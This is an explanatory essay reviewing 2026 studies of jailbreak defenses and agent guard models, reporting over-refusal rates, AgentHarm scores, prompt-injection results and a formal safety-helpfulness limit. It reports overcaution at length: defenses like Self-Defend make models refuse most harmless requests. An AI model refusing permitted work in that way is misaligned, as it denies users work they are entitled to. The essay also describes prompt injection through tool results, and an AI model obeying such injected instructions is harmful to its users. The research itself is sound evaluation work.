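A company that can't retrain a model can add defenses around it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defenses against jailbreaks on six small open-weight models. The models answered questions and had no tools, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. But the study measured lost accuracy, over-refusal and computing overhead together, which few other studies have done.

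The defenses work in very different ways:

- A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable, because some jailbreaks contain strings of gibberish.
- LlamaGuard is a separate model that checks answers for harmful content.
- PriorityGoal adds instructions to put safety ahead of helpfulness.
- Self-Defend has the model examine a request for harm before answering it.
- SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered copies of the request and compares the answers.

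The table shows what they did to Mistral 7B:

| Defense | Unsafe requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Math problems solved | Tokens written per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 436 |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 480 |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% | 435 |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 0.0% | 48% | 340 |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 468 |
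| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 2,627 |

Self-Defend almost eliminated unsafe answers, but only by making Mistral nearly useless. With Self-Defend, Mistral also refused 80.8% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, compared with 0.4% without a defense. A comparison based only on unsafe requests would have favored Self-Defend.

Zhang and colleagues' own figures are a good reason not to make the perplexity filter the default for general-purpose assistants, though they suggest it is often the safest choice because it preserved accuracy on exams. On all six models, the filter refused between 43% and 45% of ordinary requests, and it never reduced unsafe answers by more than 3.5 percentage points. Exam scores missed the filter's main drawback, its refusal of ordinary requests, because such a filter is unlikely to reject the tidy prose of exam questions, whereas real users make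 typing errors and paste in fragments.

On Llama 3.1 8B, SmoothLLM increased the time per request from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds and used about six times as much energy, while unsafe answers fell only from 7.5% to 7.0%. However, the unsafe requests in this test were plainly worded, and both SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter are meant for jailbreaks that rely on odd strings of characters. The study is therefore better evidence of their side effects than of their benefits.

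PriorityGoal seems to offer a good trade-off between safety and helpfulness on Mistral, but on Llama it raised the share of unsafe requests answered from 7.5% to 25.6% and cut math accuracy from 81% to 8%. It also cut Mistral's accuracy on health questions from 42% to 16%. LlamaGuard's effect on Mistral varied by subject too, leaving the math score unchanged but lowering the law score from 24% to 9%. A company should therefore test a defense on the model it will protect and on the work its customers do.

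### AgentHarm and refusals of harmless tasks

AgentHarm is a benchmark for the misuse of agents. It has 440 harmful tasks, made from 110 basic ones in 11 categories of harm, and harmless tasks for comparison. The harm score measures how much of the harmful tasks an agent completes, and the benign score measures the same for the harmless tasks. An agent can get a low harm score either by refusing a harmful task or by agreeing to it and failing.

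Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested three setups that check an agent's next step before the agent takes it. The first was ToolSafe, an existing system built around a guard model called TS-Guard. The other two used their own system, TRIAD, in which the guard model can approve a step, refuse the task, or explain the problem so that the agent can revise its plan. They ran TRIAD once with TS-Guard and once with Tri-Guard, a model they had trained to use all three options.

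Every arrangement made every agent refuse more harmless tasks:

| Agent | No defense | ToolSafe | TRIAD with TS-Guard | TRIAD with Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.1% | 24.4% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.1% | 22.2% | 14.8% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 10.2% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0% | No result | 11.9% | 13.6% |

Tri-Guard cut Qwen3-32B's harm score from 77 to 10, while its benign score fell from 86 to 73. Nearly all of that loss came from the agent refusing harmless tasks. On those it attempted, it scored 85 with Tri-Guard and 87 without. ToolSafe also lowered the score on attempted tasks, to 65.

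Checking also takes time. With TRIAD, the average step took 7.0 seconds instead of 1.9, which adds about 1.7 minutes to a 20-step task.

More caution brought rapidly diminishing returns. Sun and colleagues also tested an untrained guard model. When they let it reason at length before each decision, its refusals of harmful tasks rose from 97.7% to 98.3%, while its refusals of harmless tasks rose from 36.9% to 42.6%. In percentage points, the increase was almost ten times as large for harmless tasks as for harmful ones.

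The results were much better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Sun and colleagues combined 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacks and placed the attacker's instructions in tool results. On average across the four agents, Tri-Guard reduced successful attacks from 69% to 8% and raised the share of user tasks completed from 42% to 73%. Safety and usefulness improved together because the attacks had been distracting the agents from the user's task.

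A guard that only blocks can stop most attacks but leave users' tasks unfinished. On Qwen3-32B, TRIAD let through 4% of attacks with TS-Guard and 6% with Tri-Guard. But the agent completed only 0.6% of users' tasks with TS-Guard, compared with 62% with Tri-Guard, because TS-Guard had not learned to have the agent revise a plan. Revising helps because the agent can often drop the dangerous part of a job and finish the rest.

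### SafeHarbor's counterexample

*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a defense that made GPT-4o refuse more harmful tasks and fewer harmless ones. On AgentHarm, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 58.0% to 93.2%, while refusals of harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 25.0%. The score on the harmless tasks rose from 44.2 to 63.6.

Each rule in SafeHarbor pairs a prohibition with an exemption. One rule prohibits misleading emails meant to embarrass someone but allows an agent to look up public profiles. A small neural network and a search for similar harmless requests clear the obvious cases. For the rest, SafeHarbor retrieves the most relevant rules, and the agent's own model decides whether the request violates a prohibition or falls under an exemption.

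The exemptions prevent many refusals of harmless tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed them on Qwen2.5-7B, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 9.1% to 25.0%, while refusals of harmful tasks rose from 89.2% to 94.3%.

The improvement on GPT-4o did not extend to most of the other models:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% → 93.2% | 50.0% → 25.0% |
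| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% → 84.1% | 18.7% → 14.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.3% → 84.9% | 2.8% → 5.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.8% → 94.3% | 1.1% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 89.2% | 0.0% → 9.1% |
| Mistral-8B | 0.0% → 86.9% | 0.0% → 21.0% |

SafeHarbor reduced refusals of harmless tasks only for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had already been refusing many of them. It can apparently correct an overcautious model, but the other four models were hardly overcautious before. GPT-5 may be the most relevant case for a current developer. With SafeHarbor, it refused 15.6 percentage points more of the harmful tasks and 2.8 points more of the harmless ones, a trade-off many companies would accept.

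When Liu and colleagues tested LlamaGuard as a filter in front of GPT-4o, refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 50% to 29%. This is odd, because a filter that can only block requests shouldn't make the model behind it refuse less often. The undefended run may have differed in some other way, such as its prompt, and if so, part of SafeHarbor's improvement could have the same cause.

Results are even harder to compare between studies. Without a defense, Qwen3-32B refused 11% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks in tests by Sun and colleagues and 41% in tests by Liu and colleagues. Both studies nominally used the same benchmark and model, so prompts, settings and judges can evidently affect refusal rates as much as some defenses do.

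### One score for two opposite choices

Sun and colleagues combine the two AgentHarm scores into one. With the benign score *B* and the harm score *H* both on a scale from 0 to 1, they take the harmonic mean of *B* and 1 − *H*:

score = 2*B*(1 − *H*) ÷ (*B* + 1 − *H*)

A harmonic mean is low if either of its parts is low. An agent that refuses everything (*B* = 0, *H* = 0) scores 0, and so does an agent that does everything it is asked (*B* = 1, *H* = 1). An ordinary average of *B* and 1 − *H* would give both agents 0.5, the same as an agent that does half of the harmless work and half of the harmful work.

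The combined score is therefore good at exposing useless or reckless agents, but it is much less helpful for choosing between reasonable ones. In an invented example, a permissive agent has *B* = 0.70 and *H* = 0.40, and a cautious agent has *B* = 0.50 and *H* = 0.10:

- Permissive agent: 2 × 0.70 × 0.60 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.65
- Cautious agent: 2 × 0.50 × 0.90 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.64

The scores are almost equal, even though the permissive agent does 40% more harmless work and four times as much harm. A hospital and a games studio would probably want different agents, and the score wouldn't help either of them choose.

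This happened with GPT-5.1. Compared with no defense, Tri-Guard lowered the harm score from 21.7 to 13.7 but also lowered the benign score from 82.4 to 74.1, so the overall score barely changed, from 80.3 to 79.7 out of 100.

The score also doesn't account for how often people ask for harmful things. Suppose the two invented agents each receive 1,000 harmless tasks worth $5 each and 10 harmful ones, and that *B* and *H* are the shares of harmless and harmful tasks they complete. The permissive agent completes 200 more harmless tasks, worth $1,000, and three more harmful ones, so it is the better choice unless each harmful task does more than about $333 of damage. With 100 harmful requests instead of 10, the threshold would be about $33. Researchers should report *B* and *H* separately and let people who know their own users and risks combine them.

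### When a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing

Revising plans and adding exemptions can improve both safety and helpfulness when the dangerous part of a task can be separated from the rest. But when honest users and attackers want the same help, a safeguard that relies only on their requests can't help one group and refuse the other.

A short calculation shows how strict this limit is. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of honest users' requests that are of kind *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the same share for attackers, and let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the safeguard allows such a request. For this calculation, *B* and *H* are the shares of honest and harmful requests that it allows. Then

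*B* − *H* = Σ [*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] *a*(*x*) ≤ 1 − Σ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*))

The safeguard maximizes *B* − *H* by allowing every kind of request that is more common among honest users and blocking every other kind. The sum on the right measures how much the two groups' requests overlap. If both groups ask for the same things in the same proportions, the overlap is 1 and *B* can't exceed *H*, because each refusal hinders both groups equally.

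In an invented example, 60% of defenders' requests are for patches and 40% are for working exploits, while attackers' requests are 10% for patches and 90% for exploits. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so no safeguard can make *B* more than 0.5 higher than *H*. Allowing only patches achieves this, with *B* = 0.6 and *H* = 0.1. Meeting the remaining 40% of defenders' requests would require allowing exploits, which would also meet the remaining 90% of attackers' requests.

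The limit assumes that the safeguard has only the request to base its decision on. Verified access avoids the limit by adding information about the user. This works only while the answer stays with the vetted user. If a defender publishes an exploit so that every company can test its systems, attackers can read it too.

The developer then has to compare what defenders and attackers would do with the same information. Suppose publishing a flaw leads 900 of 1,000 affected companies to fix it, while attackers break into 50 of the remaining 100. Publication reduces the number of break-ins only if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw and broken into more than 50 companies. That could easily happen if criminals already use the flaw, but may not if nobody else would have found it for years.

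None of this applies to accidental damage, because harm in the calculation depends only on which requests are allowed. When an agent makes a mistake, the user and the developer both want the task done safely, and there is no attacker whose requests look the same. The agent can accept every request and still do less harm by carrying it out differently, for example by looking up the patient's dose before changing it. If it makes a mistake anyway, a delay like Railway's can limit the damage without blocking any requests.
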